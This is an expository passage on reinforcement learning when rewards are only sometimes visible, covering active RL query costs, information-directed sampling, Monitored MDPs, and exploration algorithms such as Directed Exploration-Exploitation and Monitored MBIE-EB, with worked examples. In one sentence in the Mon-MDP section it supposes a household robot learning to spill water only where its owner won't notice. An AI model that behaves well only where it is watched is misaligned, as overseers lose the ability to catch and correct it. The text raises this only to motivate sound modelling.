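Most standard exploration rules plan as if one particular world were known, so they count the reward lost by querying but not the benefit. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor. The agent starts one cell from the left end and can move left or right. The leftmost cell holds a coin with a small reward, the rightmost a coin with a large one, and the other cells give no reward. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which gives a negative reward. A coin's reward counts toward the return even if the agent can't see it. Unless the agent discounts later rewards heavily, the best policy is to walk to the rightmost coin without pushing the button.

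Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corridor has six cells and the coins are worth 0.1 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and an episode ends when the agent takes a coin. From the start, the small coin is one step away and has a discounted value of 0.09, while the large coin is four steps away and has a discounted value of about 0.66.

An optimistic agent first assumes that both coins are worth as much as they plausibly could be, say 1. This works well if it can see every reward. It takes the near coin, sees 0.1, lowers its estimate and tries the far coin in the next episode. It sees 1 there, so it keeps going back.

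When it needs the button to see rewards, the agent compares three plans.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin without the button | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Take the right coin without the button | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Push the button, then take the right coin | 0.66 minus the button's cost | 0.66 minus the button's cost |

The agent takes the left coin and receives ⊥. This leaves its estimate at 1, so it makes the same choice in every episode and loses 0.57 each time.

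Seeing the reward for the small coin on the left just once would end this. Suppose pushing the button and collecting that coin while watching reduced the agent's total reward by 2. The agent would see 0.1 and walk right in every later episode, even without seeing the large coin's reward. Four episodes would make up for that loss. But the optimistic agent values this plan at 0.9 − 2, so it never tries the plan.

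Parisi and colleagues also consider an agent that fills in unseen rewards with predictions from a model. The model learns only from rewards the agent has seen, so if the agent never pushes the button, the predictions for the coins are just guesses.

Sparse rewards cause a different difficulty. In a sparse-reward task, most steps give no reward and the agent may take a long time to reach an informative one, but it sees that reward when it gets there. In the corridor, it can take the same coin a thousand times and learn nothing about its value. Frequent visible rewards don't necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues describe a variant in which the empty cells give visible penalties proportional to their distance from the large coin. With a penalty of 0.01 per cell of distance and no discounting, the penalties total 0.04 on the walk left and 0.10 on the walk right. The agent estimates a return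 of 0.96 for going left and 0.90 for going right, so it still takes the small coin.

### In a known world, a query is pure loss

Schulze and Evans give a general argument against optimism and posterior sampling. Let θ be one possible world, with definite rewards and dynamics. For an agent that knows θ, the value of taking action a with a query is

Q_θ(s, 1, a) = Q_θ(s, 0, a) − c,

because paying changes neither the reward nor the next state, and the agent has nothing left to learn. Fixing θ removes the belief from the Bellman equation, and with it the only possible benefit of a query.

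An optimistic agent plans for the most favourable plausible θ, while a posterior-sampling agent plans for a θ drawn from its belief. Querying is a loss under every θ, so neither agent ever queries. Krueger and colleagues conclude that such strategies "cannot tell us when to query".

Posterior sampling can even do worse than not exploring. In the earlier example, treatment A succeeds with probability 0.7 and B has a uniform prior. A random draw for B exceeds 0.7 three times in ten, so the agent gives B to about 30% of patients, which lowers their chance of success by 0.2 on average. Over fifty patients, the agent loses three successes on average and learns nothing.

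Q-learning with random exploration needs a separate argument, because it doesn't plan in a chosen world. After each step, it moves the value of the action taken towards

r − c·i + γ · (the highest estimated value in the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. If the agent fills in unseen rewards with the average of those it has seen, the targets with and without a query differ by c on average. The agent therefore learns to avoid the queried version of every action.

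An agent that explores at random makes some queries by accident. If it acts at random on 10% of steps and half of its random actions include a query, it makes about 50 queries in 1,000 steps, at a total query cost of 25 when c = 0.5. It makes them wherever it is, including in unavoidable states. Agents usually reduce random exploration over time, and the queries then stop whether or not the agent has learned enough about the rewards.

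A simple optimistic agent picks actions by their upper confidence bounds and treats the queried and unqueried versions of each action as unrelated. It also queries for a while, but only because it must try both versions to find out that the queried one is worse by c. With an exploration bonus of √(2 log t / N), where t is the number of steps so far and N the number of tries, it would query its best action roughly 35 times in 1,000 steps at c = 0.5. It would query an unavoidable action about as often.

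Parisi and colleagues tested five standard exploration methods in small environments, most of which had a small distracting reward. One method was optimism, and the other four explored randomly, three of them with bonuses for rarely tried actions. In one set of tests, which used active reinforcement learning, the agent could take a penalty of 0.2 to see its current reward. In another, it had to push a button to see rewards. The standard methods saw few rewards when seeing them carried a penalty, and they often settled on poor policies. An algorithm that explores without using reward estimates found the best policy in the vast majority of runs.

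These tests don't exactly reproduce the corridor argument. All the agents filled in unseen rewards from a model that started with guesses between −0.1 and 0.1. In most of the deterministic grids, one unseen visit to the large coin was enough to replace the optimistic estimate of 1 with such a guess. The agent could then give up on the large coin without seeing its reward. This probably helps explain why optimism also failed when half of the coin rewards were hidden at random and the agent had no way to pay to see them.

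### Seeing the next state is free

Optimism works better for learning the dynamics than for learning rewards. An agent that expects an untried door to lead somewhere good goes through it and sees where it leads, so it can correct a mistaken expectation without paying for a query. If the agent is too optimistic about a coin's reward, taking the coin without a query doesn't correct the mistake.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each visit shows the agent both a reward and a next state, so one count of visits measures how much it has learned about both. In active reinforcement learning, the agent needs separate counts of visits and queries. If its bonus for uncertain rewards shrinks with every visit, the agent becomes confident about rewards it has never seen. After 5,000 unqueried tries in 10,000 steps, the bonus above would be only 0.06. If the bonus shrinks only with queries, it stays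 high until the agent queries, and the agent may keep returning without learning anything, as in the corridor.

Because the agent can visit a state without querying its reward, it can explore first and query later. Imagine a building with 20 rooms whose connections the agent doesn't know. Every route passes through the same 18 rooms and then forks between the last two. Querying every room five times would cost 100 at c = 1. If the agent learned the layout first, it could query only the last two rooms, at a cost of 10. Until it queried them, it would have to guess at the fork, so waiting makes less sense when few episodes remain.

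A bandit has no layout to learn. As Krueger and colleagues point out, the agent should therefore try an arm it believes inferior only if it also queries. Otherwise it accepts a lower expected reward and learns nothing.

Query costs also increase the loss from comparing similar arms. If two arms' averages differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. Each try of the worse arm loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ when rewards are free to see. Queries add about c/Δ². With c = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the loss is about 10 from the worse arm and 50 from queries. With a gap of 0.01, the figures are 100 and 5,000.

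This puts active bandits in a harder class within partial monitoring, the general theory of problems where a learner may not see the rewards of its actions. Krueger and colleagues note that the worst-case loss over n steps grows as n^(2/3), compared with √n for an ordinary bandit.

### Choosing an action for its information

Standard exploration rules can still choose actions if a separate rule decides when to query, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues and of Schulze and Evans. In the corridor, an optimistic agent told to query each coin once would see rewards of 0.1 and then 1, and act optimally from then on. Once the agent stops querying, it should stop exploring to learn about rewards. In a medical setting, it would otherwise keep giving patients an inferior treatment without learning from the results.

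Avoiding actions that are certainly not the best can greatly increase a learner's loss, even when all rewards are visible. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) gives an example that reduces to three arms with average rewards of x, y and 0.99x + 0.02y, where x and y are unknown. The true values are x = 1 and y = 0, so the first arm is best and the third is a close second. The second arm's average reward is zero, but pulling it measures y directly, while the third arm's reward barely depends on y. Over n rounds, the lowest achievable loss grows as 8 log n with the second arm and 200 log n without it. Optimism and posterior sampling can't reach the lower rate because they largely stop using the second arm once it looks poor.

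Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that can choose such an action for its information. At each step, it picks the action probabilities π that minimize

Δ(π)² / g(π).

Here Δ(π) is the agent's expected regret on this step, which is how much less it expects to earn than the best action would. The information gain g(π) is the expected reduction, in bits, of its uncertainty about which action is best. An unavoidable reward provides no such information if it is unrelated to the other rewards, so an agent following the rule has no reason to pay to see it.

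*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* gives an example in which one of K actions has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An extra action has a reward of at most 1/2, but its exact reward identifies the best action. Information-directed sampling favors actions with a low ratio of squared expected regret to information gained about the best action. With K = 10, this ratio is 0.22 for the extra action and 1.73 for each of the others, so the agent takes the extra action once and then knows which action is best. Optimism and posterior sampling never take the extra action, because it can't be the best, and test the others one at a time.

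A query can be treated in the same way, as an action that is never the best but may be informative. Consider treatment A with a known success rate of 0.5, B with a uniform prior, and c = 0.5. Without a query, either treatment has an expected regret of 0.125 and gives no information. Giving B with a query raises the regret to 0.625 and yields 0.19 bits. If the agent queries with probability q, the ratio is

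(0.125 + 0.5q)² / (0.19q),

which is lowest at q = 1/4. Without the square, the ratio would be lowest at q = 1, and the agent would always query.

When A succeeds with probability 0.7, the rule queries B with probability 0.064, even though a single result can't change the choice of treatment. The rule avoids the failure of the one-step value of information because a result can still reduce the agent's uncertainty.

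The random choice matters because, in a bandit, acting without querying leaves the belief unchanged. A deterministic rule based only on the belief would therefore never query again after skipping one query. Randomizing avoids this but delays useful queries. With A at 0.7, the first query comes at about the sixteenth patient on average, whereas the optimal agent with at least 48 patients queries on the first. Information-directed sampling also ignores the horizon. With A at 0.5 and only seven patients, it still queries on the first with probability 1/4, although the optimal agent would never query.

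Russo and Van Roy assume that the agent can work out its reward from what it observes, so their guarantees don't directly cover unqueried rewards. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, extend the method to a family of problems that includes paying to see rewards. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) notes that the squared ratio remains reasonable in the harder class, which includes active bandits.

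Computing the best probabilities is easy once the agent knows each action's regret and information gain. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to randomize between more than two actions, so a program can check every pair. Ten arms, each with and without a query, give 20 actions and 190 pairs. Calculating the regrets and information gains is harder, because it can require integrals over everything the agent is uncertain about. No efficient general method exists, though numerical integration works for yes-or-no arms and random samples from the belief can give approximations in other cases.

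If the agent compares whole policies, the calculation grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states, two actions in each, and the choice of whether to query, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million, which form about 550 billion pairs. Later methods for choosing queries reduce the work by comparing only a set of candidate policies.

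## Monitored decision processes: several ways to see a reward

So far, the agent has made a yes-or-no choice about whether to pay to see its reward, and paying has always worked. Real evaluators are less dependable. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors in the home. The owner may be out, and the sensors may be broken or cover only some of the rooms. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, it sees no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. To see more rewards, the robot may have to wait until the owner comes home or move to a room with a working sensor.

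The paper keeps the reward as it is and adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The result is a monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP. The paper doesn't model the spill as a penalty delayed until the owner finds the wet floor, because the water may dry before then, or the robot may learn to spill it only where the owner won't notice.

### The environment and the monitor

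The environment (e) is an ordinary MDP, and the monitor (m) has its own states, actions, dynamics and rewards. Each step works as follows.

1. The agent sees both states, sᵉ and sᵐ, and picks an action for each process, aᵉ and aᵐ.
2. The environment produces the reward rᵉ, which depends only on sᵉ and aᵉ.
3. The monitor produces a monitor reward rᵐ, which depends on sᵐ and aᵐ. The agent always sees it.
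4. The monitor function takes rᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ and returns what the agent sees in place of rᵉ, either a number or ⊥.
5. Both states change. The next monitor state can depend on what happens in the environment, but the next environment state doesn't depend on the monitor.

The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of both rewards,

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ),

which includes every rᵉ, seen or unseen.

Active reinforcement learning is the case where the monitor has a single state and two actions, "ask" and "do nothing". If the agent asks, the monitor reward rᵐ is −c and the monitor function returns rᵉ; if it does nothing, rᵐ is 0 and the function returns ⊥. The combined reward is therefore rᵉ + rᵐ = rᵉ − c·i, where i is 1 when the agent asks and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 and a finite horizon, summing this over time steps gives the return that Schulze and Evans defined. *Generalization in Monitored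 Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that an ordinary MDP is an even simpler case, with one monitor state, one monitor action, no monitor reward and every environment reward visible.

Since the monitor can't change rᵉ, what the agent learns about a reward while it is visible still holds when it is hidden. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task doesn't change, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

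*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* distinguishes this model from a POMDP because the agent sees both the environment state and the monitor state, and only the reward may be hidden. A Bayesian agent can still treat the unknown rewards as a hidden part of the state.

### Five monitors

Parisi and colleagues, whose corridor showed why optimism never pays to see a reward, built five monitors for their experiments on exploration.

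| Monitor | When the agent sees the reward | Monitor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Always if the reward is zero, otherwise half the time at random | None |
| Ask | When it takes the "ask" action | −0.2 for each request |
| Button | While the monitor is on; pushing a button in one cell switches it on or off | −0.2 per step while on, −2 if it is still on when the agent takes a coin |
| Many experts | When it picks the one expert out of four who is available | −0.2 for the available expert, +0.001 for any other |
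| Level up | While the monitor is at its top level | −0.2 for each attempt to raise the level, 0 for doing nothing |

Only the ask monitor matches the problem in the earlier sections. With the button, the cost of seeing a reward depends on the reward's distance from the button. In one test environment, an empty six-by-six grid, the agent starts at the button in the top left corner, and a coin worth 1 lies in the bottom right corner. The agent needs ten moves to reach the coin and one more action to take it. With the ask monitor, it can see the coin's reward for 0.2. With the button, the monitor has to stay on for the whole walk, which costs 10 · 0.2 + 2 = 4, four times what the coin is worth in one episode.

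With the level-up monitor, the agent bears the cost up front. Each level has its own correct action, and a wrong one sends the monitor back to level 1. Once the monitor reaches the top level, the agent can leave it there and see every reward at no further cost until the episode ends. With four levels, an agent that knows the sequence can get from level 1 to the top in three steps, at a cost of 0.6. An agent that picks monitor actions at random needs 105 steps on average, at a cost of about 17. In most of the environments an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so random exploration would rarely reach the top before the episode ends.

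Under the many-experts monitor, the agent can see which expert is available, so it could get a reward evaluated at any step. Asking the right expert gives it −0.2, while asking a wrong one gives it 0.001 and leaves the reward unseen. Until the agent has found a coin, it sees only this difference, which favors not looking.

The random monitor is the only one that the agent can't influence. It never hides a reward of zero, so a blank (⊥) means that the reward was positive or negative. The agents in the experiments didn't use this information.

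Once the agent knows the rewards, the best policy in all of these problems is to avoid paying for monitoring. The only exception is that the agent has to switch the button monitor off if an episode starts with it on.

### When Q-learning finds the best policy

An optimal policy exists in every Mon-MDP, because the sum of the two rewards is well defined whether or not the agent sees it. The agent may still be unable to learn that policy. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives three conditions under which it can, provided there are finitely many states and actions:

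- with enough exploration, the agent can reach every combination of environment and monitor state from every other;
- for every environment state and action, the agent will eventually see the reward if it keeps exploring;
- the monitor is truthful, so it returns either the actual reward or ⊥.

The second condition can be met even if the reward is visible in only some monitor states. It is enough if the robot can sometimes wash the dishes while the owner is home. Some rewards may never become visible, which calls for a different approach.

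An example in the paper shows what goes wrong when the monitor isn't truthful. An agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and monitoring is free. Going from B to A and back gives rewards of −10 and +2, and going from B to C and back gives −1 and +1. The second trip is better, since it totals 0 instead of −8. But if the monitor clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, both trips appear to total 0.

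The proof that the conditions are sufficient uses a version of Q-learning with a table of average rewards, R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ). The agent updates the table only when it sees a reward, but uses the table's value in every Q-learning update. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often while gradually becoming greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimated value. It then sees every environment reward infinitely often, so the averages approach the true expected rewards. The updates therefore become almost the same as those of ordinary Q-learning with visible rewards, which finds an optimal policy under standard conditions on the learning rate.

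The step about averages needs one more assumption, because a truthful monitor can still hide some rewards more often than others. Suppose an action gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the monitor always shows +1 but shows −1 only half the time. All three conditions can hold, yet the visible rewards average 1/3 instead of 0. The agent can't correct for this unless it knows how the monitor selects which rewards to show. The proof works if each action's reward is always the same, or if the chance that a reward is hidden doesn't depend on its value. The random monitor doesn't meet the second condition, since it never hides zeros, but the proof still works where rewards are fixed.

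### Five ways to treat a blank

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* also tests five ways for a Q-learner to handle ⊥. The agent moves through a 3×3 grid towards a goal worth 1. In the Simple task, it can ask to see each reward, and each request gives −0.2. The Penalty task adds cells that give −10. The Button task keeps these cells but replaces asking with a button that controls the monitor, and each step with the monitor on gives −0.2. Each method settled on its own single policy across all 100 random seeds, within 10,000 steps.

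| What the agent does with ⊥ | Tasks solved | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | None | It asks only when the reward is positive and walks over penalty cells unmonitored |
| Skips the update | None | It always seeks monitoring, and in Button it moves at random when the monitor is off |
| Keeps separate values for the two kinds of reward and picks the actions with the highest sum | Simple, Penalty | In Button, it walks into a wall |
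| Keeps separate values but chooses the environment action first | Simple, Penalty | In Button, it never switches the monitor off |
| Fills it in from a table of average rewards | All three | – |

If the agent counts ⊥ as 0, it can't distinguish hiding a penalty from avoiding one. If it instead skips the update whenever the reward is ⊥, it never learns the value of acting without monitoring, even though the best policy in Simple and Penalty is never to ask to see the reward.

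Adding two separate values fails because each is calculated as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that kind of reward alone. In the top left cell with the monitor on, the environment value is highest for going down, along the safe route to the goal. The monitor value is highest for going right, over the penalty cells, because this ends the episode and the monitoring charges sooner. The sum of the two is highest for a move into the wall, so the agent makes that move instead.

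The table of average rewards avoids both problems because the agent plans with a single value for the combined reward. The agent still has to see each reward often enough, though. A Q-learner that saw every reward without having to ask always converged faster, by up to a factor of two when the rewards were noisy. Random exploration was enough to fill the table in a grid of nine cells, but in larger problems, exploration that depends on reward estimates can fail, as it did in the corridor.

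### Exploring by visit counts

Parisi and colleagues solve this by making exploration independent of rewards. Their method, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, counts how often the agent has tried each combination of state and action, including the monitor's state and action. It therefore counts taking the small coin with the monitor on separately from taking it with the monitor off.

At every step t, the agent finds the pair with the lowest count N and makes it the goal. It then computes

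β = log t / N.

If β is above a fixed threshold β̄, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. A fixed order breaks ties between equally rare pairs, so the agent doesn't change its goal halfway there.

To find its way, the agent learns a successor function for each pair. This function estimates how often the agent will visit the pair from its current position if it tries to visit as often as possible, with later visits discounted. The agent learns it by ordinary Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for visiting the pair and 0 for everything else. It always sees this reward because it knows where it is and what it has done. When each move has only one possible outcome, following the function leads to the goal by the shortest route. While the estimates are poor, the agent mixes in random actions.

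In the corridor, collecting the left coin with the monitor on soon becomes the least-visited pair. The agent then decides to try it, without using its optimistic estimate of the coin. It pushes the button, pays, and learns that the coin is worth little.

The agent needs one successor function for every state-action pair. The six-by-six grid with the ask monitor has 36 cells, five movement actions and two monitor actions, which makes 360 pairs. The agent therefore needs 360 functions with 360 entries each, or about 130,000 numbers. The paper suggests replacing the tables with a neural network in larger problems, but describes the search for the least-visited pair as harder to extend to continuous states.

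### Why exploration takes a vanishing share of the time

The agent sets out for a pair only while its count is below log t / β̄. Each trip ends with a visit, which adds one to the count. By time t, the agent can therefore have made at most log t / β̄ + 1 trips to any one pair. If a trip takes at most D steps on average from any starting point, and there are K pairs, the expected share of time spent exploring is at most

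K · D · (log t / β̄ + 1) / t.

The numerator grows only logarithmically, so the share goes to zero. Exploration never ends, because log t keeps growing and each pair eventually falls below the required count again. The agent therefore tries every pair infinitely often and is greedy almost all the time, as the convergence proof for Q-learning requires. The argument assumes the agent can reach any state from any other, since otherwise D might be infinite.

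How soon this happens depends on β̄. The experiments used 0.01, so every pair needs at least 100 · log t visits before the agent acts greedily. With 360 pairs, that takes about 470,000 steps even if the agent spreads its visits evenly. Training on this problem lasted 15,000 steps, and Parisi and colleagues confirm that the agents never reached the threshold and explored throughout.

### What failed where

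The experiments compared Directed Exploration-Exploitation with the five standard methods: pure optimism and four kinds of random exploration. Each method was tested in eight small environments, both with fully visible rewards and with each of the five monitors. Directed Exploration-Exploitation found the best policy in the vast majority of runs. Training was longer for harder monitors, up to twenty times the usual number of steps for the level up monitor.

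When rewards were visible and outcomes were deterministic, pure optimism did best, as expected. With the random monitor, which shows some rewards whatever the agent does, optimism failed but the other four methods still did fairly well. When seeing a reward required an action that carried a penalty, those four explored mostly where rewards happened to be visible, so they often settled on poor policies.

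River Swim, a chain of six cells where a current pushes the agent back, was the exception where Directed Exploration-Exploitation had no statistically significant advantage, though it did no worse than the other methods. Optimism failed there even with visible rewards, because attempts to move towards the large reward often fail. In one run of 40,000 steps with the button, Directed Exploration-Exploitation visited every state-action pair between 374 and 3,425 times. The other methods rarely visited most pairs with the monitor on and never tried some of them. Optimism ended up with values so wrong that its policy couldn't switch the monitor off.

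The new method started from pessimistic Q-values and the others from optimistic ones. Parisi and colleagues also tried pessimistic values for the four methods with random exploration, which then did significantly worse, usually because they settled for the small coins. The different starting values therefore don't seem to have given the new method an unfair advantage over those four.

### The final policy and the whole of learning

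In these experiments, Parisi and colleagues paused training 1,000 times to test the greedy policy, the one the agent would follow if it no longer explored. The score is the return in these test episodes, so it includes monitor costs from the tests but not from training, whereas the return in active reinforcement learning includes the cost of every query from the first step.

The omitted costs are large. On the six-by-six grid with the ask monitor, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, because it divided its visits evenly between asking and not asking. At 0.2 each, these queries cost 1,500. An agent that knew the best policy from the start could have collected the large coin about 1,364 times in the same number of steps, which would have earned less than the queries cost. An agent that never asked and always took the small coin, six steps away and worth 0.1, would have earned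 about 250, and so would have beaten the top-scoring method under the original objective.

Most of the queries were also unnecessary. The grid has 180 combinations of cell and movement, each with a fixed reward. Seeing each reward once would have reduced the agent's total reward by 36, plus whatever it lost by moving around to see them. The agent using Directed Exploration-Exploitation saw each about 42 times on average, because the algorithm counts visits and doesn't measure whether another look at a reward would be useful. Parisi and colleagues suggest that a version with a model of the monitor could plan to see the rewards it has observed least.

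Scoring the final policy is reasonable if training happens once and the agent then works for a long time without exploring. If the agent on the grid stopped exploring after 15,000 steps, it would need at most about 24,000 more steps to overtake the agent that always takes the small coin. In a medical trial, the patients treated during learning matter as much as later ones, so the score should include the costs of learning. Krueger and colleagues included these costs in their experiments, as did Schulze and Evans.

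The results are therefore good evidence that visit counts lead an agent to the rewards it needs, but they don't show that this method is worth its query costs. The exploration rule doesn't include the query cost, so the agent would explore the same way whether a query cost 0.002 or 20. The experiments also don't test a simple rule such as querying each action on its first N visits, which did well in Schulze and Evans's tests.

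A higher threshold would reduce the cost. With β̄ = 1 instead of 0.01, the agent on the grid could start acting greedily after about 2,900 steps, having spent roughly 290 on queries. That is still eight times the cost of seeing every reward once. Someone would also have to choose the threshold to suit the query cost and the horizon, as Krueger and colleagues had to choose α for their mind-changing cost heuristic.

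## A maze with rewards that can never be seen

Visit counts lead an agent to the rewards it needs only if it can eventually see each of them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* studies the case where some rewards always stay hidden, using a small maze called Bottleneck. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. Staying at a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, staying at some gold bars gives 0.1, and either ends the episode. Moving onto a snake or into any of several marked cells gives −10.

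At the start of each episode, the monitor is on or off at random, and the agent can switch it with a button. While the monitor is on, the agent loses 0.2 per step and sees every reward except those of the marked cells, where it always gets ⊥. The agent therefore can't learn from experience that the marked cells are as bad as the snake. Directed Exploration-Exploitation fills in unseen rewards with random guesses close to zero, so it has no reason to avoid these cells.

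### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Suppose two mazes differ only in the rewards of the marked cells, which are −10 in one and 0 in the other. Whatever the agent does, it gets the same observations with the same probabilities in both, so it can't learn which maze it is in, even though the best routes may differ. The paper calls a Mon-MDP solvable if only one reward function fits everything the agent could observe, and unsolvable otherwise. Active reinforcement learning is solvable as long as the agent can reach every state, because it can pay to see any reward it collects.

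*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* uses a looser definition, under which a problem is solvable if one policy is optimal for every reward function that fits the observations. If the agent could never see an unavoidable reward, such as one in the stem of a long-Y, it could still find the best policy. The problem would therefore be solvable under the looser definition, but not under the stricter one. In a "hopeless" problem, every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the observations, for example because the agent never sees any reward.

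For unsolvable problems, the agent needs another goal. The minimax-optimal policy is the one that would be best if every reward the agent can never see had its lowest possible value. In Bottleneck, an agent following this policy switches the monitor off if necessary and takes the shortest path to the treasure that avoids the snake and the marked cells. If a problem is solvable, there are no such rewards, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

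### What assuming the worst gives up

The marked cells in Bottleneck give the lowest possible reward, so the agent loses nothing by assuming the worst. If those cells gave 0 instead, the agent might take a needless detour. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so each extra step lowers the value of the treasure by 1%, and a six-step detour would lower it by about 6%.

The loss is greater when the hidden reward is the best one. The paper illustrates this with a choice of three actions. Going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure, but the agent never sees which. The minimax-optimal policy goes up. With the rewards from Bottleneck, it earns 0.1, and if the treasure is on the left, it misses out on another 0.9 in every episode.

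A Bayesian agent would also consider how likely the treasure is. If it believes that going left leads to the treasure with probability p, it expects a reward of p − 10(1 − p) from going left, which is more than 0.1 when p is above about 0.92. At p = 0.95, it expects 0.45 and goes left. It never finds out whether it was right either, so whether it chooses well depends on how accurate its prior is.

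Minimax planning needs a lower limit on the rewards instead of these probabilities, and the limit can change what the agent does. Suppose every path to the treasure crosses one hidden cell. The agent settles for the gold bars if the limit is −10, even if the cell is harmless, but crosses the cell and takes the treasure if the limit is −0.5.

### An algorithm in three parts

The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends an older one for ordinary MDPs called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The older algorithm estimates the rewards and dynamics from experience, adds an optimistic bonus of β/√N to each action's estimated reward, and plans as if the result were true. N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, so the bonus halves when N quadruples.

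Monitored MBIE-EB starts by giving each unknown its own bonus. The agent plans with

R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N,

where R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards so far. Nᵉ counts only the tries on which the agent saw the environment reward, Nᵐ counts tries of the monitor action, and N counts tries of the whole combination, which is what matters for learning the dynamics.

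Separate counts greatly reduce the exploration needed when the monitor is complicated. The six-by-six grid with four experts has 2,880 combinations of states and actions, but only 180 environment rewards and 16 monitor rewards. The environment rewards are the same whichever expert is available. Directed Exploration-Exploitation has to try all 2,880 combinations repeatedly.

In the marked cells, however, Nᵉ stays at zero, so the agent stays optimistic about them and keeps going back. The agent makes the same mistake in the corridor, but here no button would help.

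The second part of the algorithm therefore replaces optimism with pessimism by treating any environment reward the agent has never seen as the lowest possible, −10 in the maze. This keeps the agent out of the marked cells, but it can also keep it away from the treasure, whose reward it hasn't seen at the start either. This does little harm if the monitor always works when it is on, because optimistic starting values lead the agent to try every combination once, and one try with the monitor on shows whether a reward is visible. If the monitor works only 5% of the time, the agent will probably fail to see the reward on its first visit to the treasure and then have no reason to return.

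To correct this, the third part sets aside some episodes for trying to see new rewards. In these "observe" episodes, the agent ignores the real rewards and plans for an artificial one, an upper estimate of its chance of seeing a reward that it has never seen. After n failed tries, this estimate is

1 − e^(−b/n),

where b sets the level of confidence. The estimate is the highest chance of success at which n failures in a row would still have a probability of at least e⁻ᵇ. With b = 3, that probability is 5%, and the estimate falls from 0.95 after one failure to 0.26 after ten and 0.05 after 59. The marked cells thus become less and less attractive. Once the agent has seen a reward, the artificial reward for seeing it drops to zero. A further bonus encourages the agent to try rare combinations of states and actions.

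In the remaining "optimize" episodes, the agent plans with the pessimistic estimates. It needs enough observe episodes to find the visible rewards, but too many would keep it from using what it has learned. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes after k episodes was limited to the logarithm of k to base 1.005. Almost all of the first 1,460 episodes are observe episodes, as are about 1,850 of the first 10,000 and about 140 of the next 10,000.

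The artificial reward leaves out the monitor's charges, so the agent would plan its observe episodes the same way whether monitoring cost 0.2 per step or 20. The price affects planning only in optimize episodes. The algorithm is also best suited to rewards that never vary, as in the maze, because one observation is then enough, whereas a noisy reward requires several. In optimize episodes, the algorithm's bonus is the same whether the monitor is on or off, so it gives the agent no reason to pay for another observation. Further observations depend mainly on the bonus for rare combinations in observe episodes.

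### How rare observations slow learning

The paper proves the first limit on how long an agent needs to learn in a Mon-MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy of Monitored MBIE-EB is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, counting the environment and the monitor together. H is the maximum length of an episode, γ the discount factor and ρ the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Rewards with no chance of being visible don't count towards ρ, because more tries wouldn't help.

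The factor 1/ρ is the average number of tries needed to see a reward once, which is 20 at ρ = 0.05. If each try takes one step with the monitor on, seeing the reward once costs 4 on average instead of 0.2, and seeing it ten times costs 40.

In the proof, this factor matters only when 1/ρ is larger than roughly the number of states. Otherwise, learning the dynamics takes longer than learning the rewards, and |S| replaces 1/ρ in the formula. When ρ is 0.05, 1/ρ is 20, which is less than the 22 states of a maze with 11 cells and a monitor that can be on or off. Learning in Bottleneck still slowed as rewards became harder to see. Moves in Bottleneck are deterministic, so the agent can learn where an action leads by trying it once, much faster than in the proof's worst case.

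The paper uses a bandit with k arms to show that the factor 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable for any algorithm. In an ordinary bandit, finding an arm within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ can take on the order of k/ε² · log(1/δ) pulls, whatever the algorithm. If each reward is visible only with probability ρ, pulls with hidden rewards give the agent no information, so it needs 1/ρ times as many pulls.

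This lower limit doesn't justify the other factors in the formula. It contains 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and a bandit has no later states to plan for. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion, so the formula isn't a useful estimate of how long an agent would need in practice.

The theorem also seems to need a correction for very small ρ, because it sets the number of observe episodes without taking ρ into account. Suppose the observe episodes give the agent 10,000 tries at a reward that is visible once in a million tries. The agent has a 99% chance of never seeing the reward and may then avoid it permanently, even if it is the best one in the problem. Making the number of observe episodes grow with 1/ρ would prevent this.

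### Results in the maze and on 48 benchmarks

The experiments compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed Exploration-Exploitation over 30 runs. As in the earlier tests of that method, the score left out monitoring costs during training.

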